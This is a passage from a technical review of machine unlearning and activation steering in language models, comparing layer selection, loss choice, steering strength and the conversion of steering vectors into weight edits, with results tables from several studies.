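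The results conflict less than they seem to, because Agrawal and Huang never trained the middle or late layers on their own. Their experiment shows that training early layers can work in OLMo-7B, but it doesn't show that early layers work best. Causal tracing doesn't establish which layers work best either, and it didn't for ROME. The remaining difference could come from the models, which also vary in size, or from the strength of the training.

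Which target layer works depends on both the model and the loss. In the earlier RMU experiments, the same layer could work for Mistral-7B but badly damage Yi-6B. Adaptive RMU worked at many layers where ordinary RMU failed. A developer therefore can't safely copy a layer number from a paper that used a different model or loss.

### Choosing a layer for each token

Even within one model, the best place to intervene may differ from token to token. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one on all of TOFU, which has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and the other on the same data without the 5% to be forgotten. Unlearning should make the first model behave like the second, which serves as the reference.

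The reference model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget answers correctly, since grammar and the question make many of them easy to guess. Accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers replaced one of its activations, at the last token before the prediction, with the corresponding activation from the fully trained model. The reference model had not been trained on these facts, so the missing information must have come from the new activation.

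For each token that the reference model couldn't predict on its own, Kim and colleagues found the earliest layer from which the transplant always worked. This layer varied widely between tokens. The model is still forming the answer before this point, and later layers mainly convert the answer into output, which even a model without the facts can do.

A developer normally has no reference model, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the "logit lens". This applies the model's final vocabulary matrix to an intermediate activation to see which token scores highest. TULIP picks the earliest layer where the correct token scores highest at that layer and every later one. The forget loss is the squared cosine similarity between that layer's activation and the correct token's output vector, so training makes the two perpendicular. A retain loss keeps the activations on retain data close to their original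 values at every layer.

This method computes the forget loss at the chosen layer, but training can change all the layers before it. If the boundaries for two tokens are layers 12 and 28, training on the second token can change layers that convert the first into output. The model's utility score was still about the same as the reference model's (0.94), which suggests that a carefully chosen loss can protect retained answers even when training changes many layers.

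When Kim and colleagues instead read every token at the same layer, forgetting worked best near the end of the model, but never as well as when they read each token at its own estimated boundary. Utility stayed stable at most layers. Forgetting also weakened when they read tokens before or after their estimated boundaries.

They next applied four older losses at the same boundaries. Forget quality is the p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with the reference model. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. Utility measures how much the model's output overlaps with correct answers about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts.

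| Loss | Utility, original | Utility, with boundaries | Forget quality, original | Forget quality, with boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

The three losses normally computed from the model's output gained 7 to 15 percentage points of utility, while RMU, which is already computed from an intermediate layer, gained none. This fits the explanation that losses applied at the output damage layers needed for every answer. Each result comes from one run, and forget quality is noisy. NPO's forget quality averaged 0.24 over three runs in the main experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so its apparent gain in forgetting could be chance. Gradient ascent still failed the test with boundaries.

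### Attention or MLP matrices

The damage also depends on which matrices within a layer are trained. In the experiment on OLMo-7B, training only the MLPs of layers 0 to 5 lowered the MMLU score by 3.2 points, and training only the attention matrices lowered it by 3.7. But the model could still answer 61% of the forget questions after attention training, compared with 29% after MLP training. Attention training therefore removed more general knowledge for each fact forgotten, although the MLPs of this model contain about twice as many weights.

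The ranking reverses on the retain questions. The model answered 95.8% of them after attention training but 83.9% after MLP training. Agrawal and Huang conclude that training only the MLPs is most effective, but it did more damage than attention training to facts in the same format as the forget data.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also favour the MLPs in *KUDA*. They use causal tracing to find a run of neighbouring layers whose MLPs matter most for recalling the target, then update only the last MLP matrix in each layer, which in Llama models is the down-projection. They argue that attention carries context between tokens in every task, so changing it could weaken general language ability. They report that a separate test supports this.

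KUDA reduced the model's utility by 1.7% on WMDP and 3.1% on MUSE, a test based on news articles and books. The choice of matrix is only part of the reason these losses were small. Like AlphaEdit, KUDA also removes parts of each update that would affect directions used by the retain data, though it permits some overlap.

The down-projection isn't always the best matrix to change. In the rank-one safety experiments, changing only the up-projections preserved reasoning better. Those updates taught a model to refuse without removing its knowledge, whereas unlearning aims to remove it, so the best matrix for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other.

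### How much one update can remove

The amount of content to remove can matter more than the number of layers updated. Agrawal and Huang's final contest run on OLMo-7B still updated only layers 0 to 5, but it used about twice as much data. MMLU fell to 27.5%, close to guessing, whereas their earlier all-layer run on the smaller dataset had left it at 39.1%. They attribute the larger loss to overfitting and suggest that bigger models need fewer training steps. Their α could not prevent this loss because it responds only to the retain data.

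Kim and colleagues tested larger removals on TOFU. The table gives forget quality, then utility, for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.24 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.94 |
| RMU | 0.54 / 0.94 | 0.14 / 0.94 | 0.04 / 0.94 |
| TULIP | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.94 |

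For this model, larger removals mostly led to worse forgetting, with little or no further loss of utility. Smaller models lost more utility. With NPO, the utility of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.78 with 40 questions to 0.46 with 400, while with TULIP it stayed at 0.81.

Some of the drop in forget quality comes from the statistical test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and detects smaller gaps when it has more questions. A gap of 0.15 gives a p-value of about 0.76 with 40 questions per model but less than 0.001 with 400, so the same imperfect forgetting can pass the test on a small set and fail it on a large one.

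Removing a whole subject is harder still. On Zephyr-7B, TULIP reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 42.7% to 26.7%, nearly chance, and MMLU fell by only 0.3 points. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.7% to only 37.0%, and MMLU fell by about 6 points. The retain texts in this experiment were close in subject to the forget texts, a similarity that had also hampered RMU. Choosing a layer for each token did not remove the overlap between hazardous and ordinary biology.

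An update that works at full precision may also fail after compression. Users often store each weight in 4 bits, and rounding to 4 bits erases far larger changes than rounding to bfloat16. Ranjan and colleagues found that only 0.7% of the changes from whole-model gradient ascent were at least half the distance between rounding values, compared with 5.6% for their selected layers.

Concentrating the update therefore helped but did not prevent recovery. After 4-bit compression, their model's verbatim memory rose from 1.24 to 2.44 and its utility fell from 2.90 to 2.04. TULIP's forget quality on the 5% task fell from 0.89 to 0.30, with almost no change in utility.

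### Hundreds of requests in a row

A developer might make many small removals to avoid a large one, and privacy requests arrive over time anyway. Each update then starts from a model that earlier updates have already changed, as in repeated fact editing. In *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a single gradient-ascent update did little harm to Llama-3-8B, but accuracy on both forget and retain data fell rapidly after only 25 requests.

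They created 600 artificial records containing personal details, imitation copyrighted works and harmful claims. After training each model on all of them, they removed 300 from the model, one request at a time. Their method, FIT, skips passages that largely repeat earlier requests. It also uses a gentler unlearning loss for requests where small changes to the input would strongly affect the model's loss, because such requests tend to cause more damage.

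For each request, FIT sets the weights of one layer at a time to zero and measures the effect on the model's loss:

score_i = | loss without layer i − original loss |.

It then updates the attention and MLP matrices of the top 25% of layers. In Llama-3-8B, this means eight layers, or 21.7% of all weights. Xu and colleagues chose 25% after comparing different percentages on this model. They argue that updating too many layers harms utility, while updating too few leaves knowledge that an attacker can recover. They use a percentage so that the method updates more layers in deeper models.

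A layer that contains a super weight could score highly in this ranking even if it has little to do with the request, because removing that layer would disrupt almost any text. The score from Ranjan and colleagues accounts for the retain data, but FIT's does not. FIT also selects layers separately for each request, so a long series of requests may change more than a quarter of the model.

Xu and colleagues measure retained utility against a model trained only on the retain data:

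utility = 1 − | R / R_ref − 1 |, with a minimum of 0.

R combines the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between that answer and the model's output, and next-token accuracy. R_ref is the same score for the reference model. If R is 0.6 and R_ref is 0.8, utility is 0.75. Forgetting is calculated the same way on the forget data, so a model that produces gibberish scores close to zero on both. The table shows retained utility for Llama-3-8B, with GSM8K accuracy after the last request.

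| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT, top 25% of layers | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 57.0% |
| FIT without layer selection | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 55.0% |
| FIT without choosing a loss per request | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 14.1% |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 53.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% |

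Removing layer selection, which presumably allowed every layer to change, reduced final utility from 0.71 to 0.48 and the forgetting score, where higher is better, from 0.73 to 0.40. Using one loss for every request was far more damaging, even with layer selection, so updating only a quarter of the layers did not protect the model from an unsuitable loss.

Most of FIT's decline came between 60 and 120 requests, though the exact timing is uncertain because Xu and colleagues interpolated the intermediate reference scores. Utility stayed at or above 0.94 for Llama-2-7B-Chat but fell from 0.90 to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B before recovering slightly.

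MMLU scores did not reflect all of the damage. After 300 requests, Qwen3-14B scored less than a point below its reference model on MMLU but more than 10 points below it on GSM8K (74.3% against 84.8%). Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost less than a point on MMLU and 11 points on GSM8K.

Xu and colleagues also warn that an attacker could submit many deletion requests to degrade a model. Batching requests would reduce the number of updates, but each update would have to remove more.

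## Steering activations at many layers and tokens

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but it can make the model write gibberish, as RMU can. The damage depends on how far steering moves the activations and how many layers and tokens it affects.

The most common form adds a vector v to the residual stream h at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour that v represents. To obtain v, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as toxic and civil comments, and subtract one average activation from the other:

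v = average h on toxic texts − average h on civil texts.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard version of steering, contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds its vectors by averaging activations over the model's own outputs, sorted by whether they show the behaviour, and later converts the vectors into weight edits. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) points out that such averages also pick up unrelated content and that a few tokens can dominate them. Steering therefore tends to change more than the intended behaviour.

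Suppose the average activation is (4, 1) on toxic texts and (1, 1) on civil ones, so v is (3, 0). With α = −1, steering moves a toxic activation of (5, 2) to (2, 2), which is closer to the civil average. But steering applies the same shift to every token, so it also moves a civil activation of (1, 2) to (−2, 2), which is further from the civil average.

### How additions build up across layers

Like a layer's own output, a vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. If steering adds αv_i at each of several layers, the stream at the end is

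h_final = h_start + (sum of all the layers' outputs) + (sum of all the αv_i).

Adding a vector of length 5 at each of ten layers shifts a residual stream of length 60 by 50, if all ten vectors point the same way, at right angles to the original stream, and later layers do not counteract them. The stream's length rises to √(60² + 50²) ≈ 78 and its direction turns by about 40 degrees. Normalisation then shrinks the original content to 60/78, or 77%, of its usual size.

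The total also depends on how similar the vectors' directions are. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.65 between the vectors of the most effective layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Vectors added, each of length 5 | Total shift | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 5° |
| Ten, at right angles to each other | 16 | 15° |
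| Ten, with pairwise similarity 0.65 | 41 | 35° |
| Ten, all in the same direction | 50 | 40° |

Real layers respond to the shift, so these figures are only a guide. According to *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026), later layers may partly reverse the shift, which weakens steering at a single layer, or the changes may compound and push the model too far. The shift can also change direction as it passes through later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering the last layer shifted the final activations in a very different direction from steering earlier layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.21.

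The same vector also has less effect on a longer stream, and the stream usually gets longer in later layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of steering a model towards a particular language, found that strong steering severely damaged coherence when applied in early layers but not in late ones. Researchers therefore often set the strength as a share of the stream's length. In the example above, one vector has a relative strength of 5/60, or 8%.

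*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose to be calmer or stormier, starting from passages of Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*. It tested 28 layers and eight relative strengths from 5% to 50%. Steering changed the tone most in the middle layers at moderate to high strength. Coherence, as graded by another language model, fell as the strength rose, so the settings that controlled tone best were also among the most damaging to coherence.

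### Steering a random share of tokens

Steering usually applies to every token the model generates. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is necessary. They steered one middle layer of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, either to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic or to make neutral text express fear or sadness.

They obtained v with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. For each behaviour, they took the ten features whose average activity differed most between texts with and without that behaviour, added up the features' directions, and scaled the sum to length 1.

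At each token t, a random draw then decided whether to steer:

h_t ← h_t + m_t · αv, where m_t is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

This is a Bernoulli variable, a coin flip with adjustable odds. At p = 1, the method steers every token.

The researchers first varied α while steering every token. As α rose, the effect on behaviour grew and then levelled off. Perplexity and repetition stayed stable at low strengths but rose sharply beyond a certain point. For each task, the researchers chose a strength just below that point (2 to 2.5 for Llama, 30 to 35 for Gemma) and kept it fixed while varying p. A toxicity classifier and an emotion classifier scored the texts from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Gemma.

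| Tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering about half the tokens achieved 90% of the toxicity reduction from steering 87% of them, but only 43% as much fear. On Llama, setting p to 0.5 achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token, and setting it to 0.7 achieved more than 75% of the gain in both emotions.

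A second version steered only the first 32 or 64 tokens of a text, and each text was steered with probability p or left alone. With the 32-token window, toxicity fell by roughly 0.20 to 0.26 per steered text, calculated as the average reduction divided by the share of texts steered. The 64-token window did little better. At the highest p, however, doubling the window nearly doubled the gain in fear. A civil opening may be enough to keep the rest of a text civil, while fear seems to require steering more tokens.

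Perplexity has a slightly different meaning in these experiments, where GPT-2, an older model, was used to measure how predictable the steered model's own text was. Repetitive text can be very predictable, so the researchers also counted how often sequences of three or four tokens recurred. For Gemma on the toxicity task, perplexity and both repetition scores rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, and all three were at the high end when every token was steered.

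Steering can visibly damage a model's output even when it works. When every token was steered towards fear, one model continued the neutral prompt "Keep in mind this" with a story about being alone in dark woods, and the fear score rose from 0.018 to 0.98. The story includes the ungrammatical sentence "But I don still coming back into the forest every day."

Because α stayed fixed, steering fewer tokens also meant less steering overall, so the better fluency at low p doesn't show that steering a random subset of tokens is safer than steering every token more weakly. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best α tended to rise as p fell, and that raising either one moved the activations further from their original values, so the two settings partly substitute for each other. Steering also has some effect on unsteered tokens, because attention in later layers reads from the steered tokens before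 them.

### Norm preservation and clamping

Eshraghi and colleagues used three safeguards in all their main experiments. Two of them act on the activations. Norm preservation rescales the steered activation h̃ to the length of the original:

h̃ ← h̃ · ‖h‖ / ‖h̃‖.

In the example with ten layers, applying this correction once at the end would shorten the stream from 78 back to 60 but leave it turned by 40 degrees. The next attention part would receive the same input either way, because the model rescales the stream there anyway. Later layers would then have their usual influence on the stream, because they would add their outputs to one of normal length.

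Clamping limits how far the activation can go along the steering direction. If v has length 1, the dot product s = h̃ · v measures the activation's component in that direction. Clamping moves s to the nearest value ŝ in an allowed range and corrects the activation to match:

h̃ ← h̃ + (ŝ − s)v.

The researchers used a range of 0 to 40. In the ten-layer example, this would cut the shift from 50 to 40 and the turn from 40 to 34 degrees. The lower limit can also help, since it would move the civil activation that steering had pushed to (−2, 2) back to (0, 2).

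The third safeguard, a repetition penalty, lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already used. On part of the Gemma toxicity task, turning on all three safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. Eshraghi and colleagues did not test them separately, so norm preservation and clamping may account for only part of the improvement, especially the drop in repetition. They say the improvement did not come from weaker steering, since they applied the same steering in both conditions. But clamping can weaken the steering, and they don't report how much toxicity fell with the safeguards off.

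Steering can damage fluency even when it preserves the length of the activations. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a chosen plane, which never changes their length. With one choice of plane, perplexity stayed low and stable at every angle, but with another it fluctuated widely and the model sometimes produced gibberish.

Another way to avoid overshooting is to remove a component instead of adding one. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify a small set of directions that make toxic words more likely. At the last layer only, they subtract some or all of the activation's component along these directions, so an activation with no such component does not change. This cut the toxicity of Mistral-7B's output by 38%.

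### Steering one layer or several

Steering several layers often has a stronger effect than steering one. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes text, sound and images, towards a joyful tone. At a relative strength of 12% per steered layer, steering layer 18 alone raised the joy score by 0.15, while steering layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55.

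Joy steering raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39 but barely changed a fluency score or accuracy on GSM8K. GSM8K accuracy was only 16% before steering, so that test could not have detected much damage.

The choice of layer also mattered. Steering only layer 27, the last layer, raised the joy score by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between 0.02 and 0.55 to layer position. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplied the effect by about seven, and steering four layers instead of one multiplied it by another 3.6. But steering four layers at the same strength also adds about four times as much to the activations in total, so the second increase may come from that larger total rather than from the number of layers.

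Saadatinia and colleagues compared one-layer and multi-layer CAA at strengths that kept perplexity within a set limit. On toxic web prompts, steering several layers lowered the toxicity score by 0.070 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.114 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.022 and 0.090 for steering one layer. When they steered away from anger, the multi-layer version did slightly better on Llama and slightly worse on Gemma. The comparison is useful for a developer with a fixed tolerance for lost fluency, but the total steering strength may differ between the two versions.

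One method steers several layers using only features that point in similar directions from one layer to the next. Without this requirement, fluency collapsed on the hardest behaviours. Similar vectors add up to a larger total shift than unrelated ones, yet they preserved fluency better, so the size of the total shift can't be the only cause of damage.

Extending steering to every layer does not always help. *First-Order Steering* (2026) steered stylistic features such as sophisticated language. Moving from one layer to all of them raised average adherence from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model, barely changed it on Gemma, and lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on Mistral.

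### Number of layers or total strength?

None of these experiments on toxicity or tone held the total steering strength fixed while varying the number of layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono came closest. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B towards six personality traits, including conscientiousness. They asked each model yes-or-no questions about each trait, had it explain its answer in 200 tokens, and measured the explanation's perplexity with a version of GPT-2.

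The experiments steered K layers, with K from one to five, and also all 32. The strength at each layer was either 1 or 1/√K. A strength of 1/√K keeps the total constant only if the vectors are at right angles to each other. If they all point the same way, the total grows in proportion to √K. However, two layers at strength 1 and four layers at strength 0.5 both add up to 2, so these two settings vary the number of layers at the same nominal total.

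The table shows the rise in perplexity for two traits in Llama. When steering up to five layers, the researchers chose the layers with the largest average effect on the trait.

| Layers steered | Strength at each | Sum of strengths | Conscientiousness | Desire for allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 810 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 24 | 810 |
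| 32 | 0.18 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 14.4 |

Steering two layers at full strength raised perplexity by an average of 3.0 over all six traits, and steering four at half strength raised it by 3.3. Steering four layers at full strength raised it by 142.5, or by 9.0 without the extreme case of allies. In this comparison, total strength therefore mattered far more than the number of layers. However, the two settings with equal total strength both steered only mildly, so there was little damage to compare, and adding up the strengths ignores differences in the vectors' lengths and directions.

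The last two rows have similar sums, but steering all 32 layers weakly did much less harm than steering five at full strength. This doesn't prove that spreading the steering across more layers is safer, because the five layers were the most effective ones and many of the 32 have little influence on the answer.

When all 32 layers of Llama were steered at full strength, explanations collapsed for three traits, and the probability of the answer that matched the trait fell by 12 to 32 percentage points. For conscientiousness, perplexity fell by 17 even though the answers became much worse. The same steering barely affected Aya, so a total strength that is safe for one model may be far too high for another.

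When Llama's text collapsed, the length of its final activations stayed about the same. Nelwan and Wicaksono conclude that the steering direction had displaced the rest of the content, and that preserving the norm would not be enough to reverse this. They therefore choose the layers separately for each prompt and stop adding layers when the next one brings no further gain. On Llama, always steering three layers raised perplexity by 9.4. Their method steered 2.6 layers on average and raised it by 5.6, while keeping nearly all of the intended effect.

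## Turning an activation edit into a weight edit

Steering needs extra code that changes the activations every time the model runs. A developer may prefer to build the same change into the weights so the model works with standard software. Trying steering also takes less compute than training, so its results might help plan a weight update. Both uses depend on how closely an activation edit and a weight edit match. One kind of steering matches a weight edit exactly, but most weight edits shift activations much more for some inputs than for others, which a fixed steering vector can't do.

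### A fixed vector on every token

Suppose steering adds αv to the output of a layer's MLP for every token. The layer then computes

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′) + αv.

A bias is a stored vector that a layer adds to its output for every input. Llama's MLPs have none, but a developer could give the down-projection a bias of 4,096 numbers and set it to αv. The edited model then does the same calculation as the steered model, so all later activations and output probabilities are the same apart from rounding, and so are perplexity, repetition and test scores. This also holds for several layers at once, so a combination of vectors that ruins fluency when added by steering will also ruin it when stored as biases.

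An activation edit is equivalent to a bias only if it adds the same vector at every token, including those in the prompt. CAA usually doesn't add its vector at the user's prompt tokens, whereas a bias does, and this affects later tokens through attention. A fixed bias also can't reproduce norm preservation or clamping, because their corrections depend on the activation. Nor can it reproduce an edit that uses different layers for each prompt.

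Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tested how much a model can learn from added vectors that are the same for every input. They froze the original weights, added a vector at the end of every layer, and trained these vectors with RL on mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 131,072 trained numbers, or 0.0016% of the model's parameter count. The table shows GSM8K accuracy after training on GSM8K.

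| Model | Before | Fixed vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The gains look larger than they are because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box. The scores near zero probably reflect a failure to use that format more than an inability to do the mathematics. On the three models without instruction training, fixed vectors fell 5 to 7 points short of full training, and LoRA closed most of the gap. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the residual stream. They did not test whether the models had lost other abilities.

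### Weight edits depend on the input

A change ΔW to a weight matrix shifts the matrix's output by ΔW·x, which varies with the input x. If the change is rank-one, vkᵀ, the shift is v times the dot product k·x. The next table compares this rank-one edit with steering, for a vector v of length 5 added at right angles to a residual stream of length 60.

| Overlap k·x | Steering adds | Stream turns by | Rank-one edit adds | Stream turns by |
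|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v | 5° | nothing | 0° |
| 1 | v | 5° | v | 5° |
| 10 | v | 5° | 10v | 40° |

If nine tokens in ten have an overlap of 0 and the tenth has an overlap of 10, both edits shift the stream by v on average. But steering shifts every token by v, while the weight edit leaves nine unchanged and shifts the tenth by 10v. This helps if the large overlaps occur only in dangerous requests, but if they occur at full stops, the weight edit could do far more damage than the steering experiment suggested.

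Any weight edit splits into a constant part and a varying part. If μ is the average input, then

ΔW·x = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(x − μ).

The constant part, ΔW·μ, is the same for every token, so it is equivalent to steering with a fixed vector. The varying part averages to zero over all inputs, and an experiment with a fixed vector does not measure its effect.

In a transformer built for easy editing, the varying part can be very useful. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a model whose units are nearly always fully on or fully off, and off for most tokens. Edits at these units in the deep layers were 50 to 184 times more local than edits at conventional neurons. Ordinary models have fewer units like these.

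Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, studied steering that does vary with the input but still converts exactly into weights. They trained a quadratic probe, a classifier that gives an activation x the score xᵀPx + w·x + b, where P is a symmetric matrix. Steering moves x in the direction that raises the score fastest:

x + α(2Px + w) = (I + 2αP)x + αw.

If x is the output of a weight matrix W, a developer can get the same result as steering x by replacing W with (I + 2αP)W and adding a bias of αw. Zhu and Khalili prove that this conversion is impossible for any smooth score more complex than a quadratic. It also fails if the steering acts on the whole residual stream, because earlier layers' contributions bypass the layer unchanged, and that path has no weight matrix to absorb the multiplication by I + 2αP.

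They then tested whether varying the shift helps. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they steered Llama-2-7B with the probe and then with a frozen version that always used the average direction. The varying shift scored 20.4% for truthful and informative answers, and the frozen one scored 13.5%. But a difference of averages, which is also a fixed vector, scored 18.8%, so much of the gap comes from the frozen version's poor choice of direction. The varying shift also had worse perplexity on ordinary text, about 11.1 against 8.8 for the difference of averages. The measured KL divergences were nearly identical, which is hard to reconcile with that gap.

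*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed trained vectors with trained rank-one shifts that vary with the input. On six tasks with Gemma-3-1B, the fixed vectors scored an average of 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, while the varying shifts scored 1.5 points below. On Llama-3.2-1B, the fixed vectors and varying shifts scored about the same, at 2.6 and 2.8 points below. Varying the shift helps some models learn a task, but these tests don't show whether it also protects their other abilities.

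### Steering on only some tokens

A bias can't reproduce steering that applies to only some tokens, because attention mixes the tokens in proportions that depend on the text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* derives what happens when steering adds the same vector s to every vector u_t that attention averages. The attention weights a_t always sum to 1, so

Σ a_t(u_t + s) = Σ a_t u_t + s,

and the result simply shifts by s. If only some tokens receive s, the result shifts by s multiplied by the share of attention that those tokens get. This might be 0.7s for one word and 0.1s for the next.

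A larger weight change could approximate some of these cases. For example, a weight change that steers only the first 32 tokens would need an input direction k that reflects a token's position. But fixed weights always compute the same function of the text, so they can't decide at random whether to steer each token. A user also can't switch off a weight edit halfway through an answer, as they can with steering. A developer can restore the original weights, but this changes the model for everyone who uses that copy.

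### From steering vectors to weight edits

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun and colleagues convert steering vectors into many small weight edits without any training. They treat each attention head and each MLP neuron as a separate component. Its matrix W, which for a neuron is one column of the down-projection, turns the component's input h into an output Wh that joins the residual stream. The edit is

ΔW = λ · v̂k̂ᵀ, with k̂ = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖,

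where v̂ is the steering vector for that layer, scaled to length 1. Substituting k̂ gives a simpler description:

W + ΔW = W + c · v̂v̂ᵀW, with c = λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖.

The edit multiplies the part of the component's output that lies along v̂ by 1 + c and leaves the rest unchanged. If v̂ is (1, 0) and c is 0.25, an output of (2, 3) becomes (2.5, 3), while (0, 3) stays the same. Steering with a strength of 0.5 would change both outputs, to (2.5, 3) and (0.5, 3).

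The size λ depends on how closely the component's average output points along v. Let g be the cosine similarity between v and Wμ, where μ is the component's average input. Then

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β)).

ρ limits the strength of the edits, and β controls how many components receive one. With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.8, components with a similarity between −0.16 and 0.16 stay unchanged. A similarity of 0.20 gives λ = 1, and −0.24 gives λ = −2. The negative value weakens a component that usually pushes away from v, so on average every edit pushes towards v, as steering does.

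In one ablation, Sun and colleagues tested whether it matters which inputs trigger the edit. They kept the same components and the same λ but replaced k̂ with each component's average input, so the edits responded strongly to almost any typical text. Each cell gives the result on the target behaviour, then average accuracy on mathematics, coding and common-sense questions.

| Model and aim | Original k̂ | Average input as k̂ |
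|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusing jailbreaks | 88.2% / 28.0% | 87.9% / 21.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, refusing jailbreaks | 73.2% / 40.2% | 77.5% / 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, truthfulness | 53.1% / 62.7% | 50.4% / 25.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT, truthfulness | 57.0% / 44.4% | 55.8% / 44.7% |

The change had little effect on the target behaviours but lowered capability in three of the four models, most in Llama-3. Two edits to the same components can therefore change the target behaviour about equally but reduce capability by very different amounts.

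Editing every component instead of a selected few was even worse, reducing the accuracy of Mistral and Llama-3 to zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse edits are essential. But their dense version also gave a nonzero λ to very many weakly related neurons, so the total change may have been much larger. The experiment does not separate the effect of the number of edits from the effect of their total size.

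### How far steering and weight edits can go

Sun and colleagues also increased the steering strength step by step and compared the results with Steer2Edit. The table shows each model's average refusal rate under two kinds of jailbreak attack and its average accuracy on the same three types of capability test.

| Model | Edit | Refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
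| | Steering, strength 1 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| | Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| | Steering, strength 2 | 57.7% | 23.0% |
| | Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | None | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| | Steering, strength 0.5 | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| | Steering, strength 1 | 80.3% | 62.8% |
| | Steering, strength 1.2 | 76.5% | 45.8% |
| | Steer2Edit | 98.2% | 76.0% |

In both models, steering past a certain strength lowered refusals as well as capability, presumably because the output was becoming incoherent. Steer2Edit produced far more refusals than steering did at any strength. On Qwen it did so with almost no loss of capability, but on Llama it cut GSM8K accuracy from 48.3% to 26.9%. If 79% refusals were enough on Llama, steering at strength 1 would sacrifice much less capability. A weaker version of Steer2Edit might do better, but the comparison includes only one of its settings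 for Llama.

The weight edits also had more tuning, because Steer2Edit has three settings, which the researchers chose by searching many combinations on validation data, while steering has only a strength. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, Steer2Edit had a clear advantage when a separate test was used to measure over-refusal. At about the same rate of wrong refusals (66%), it refused 88% of the jailbreaks, compared with 61% for steering.

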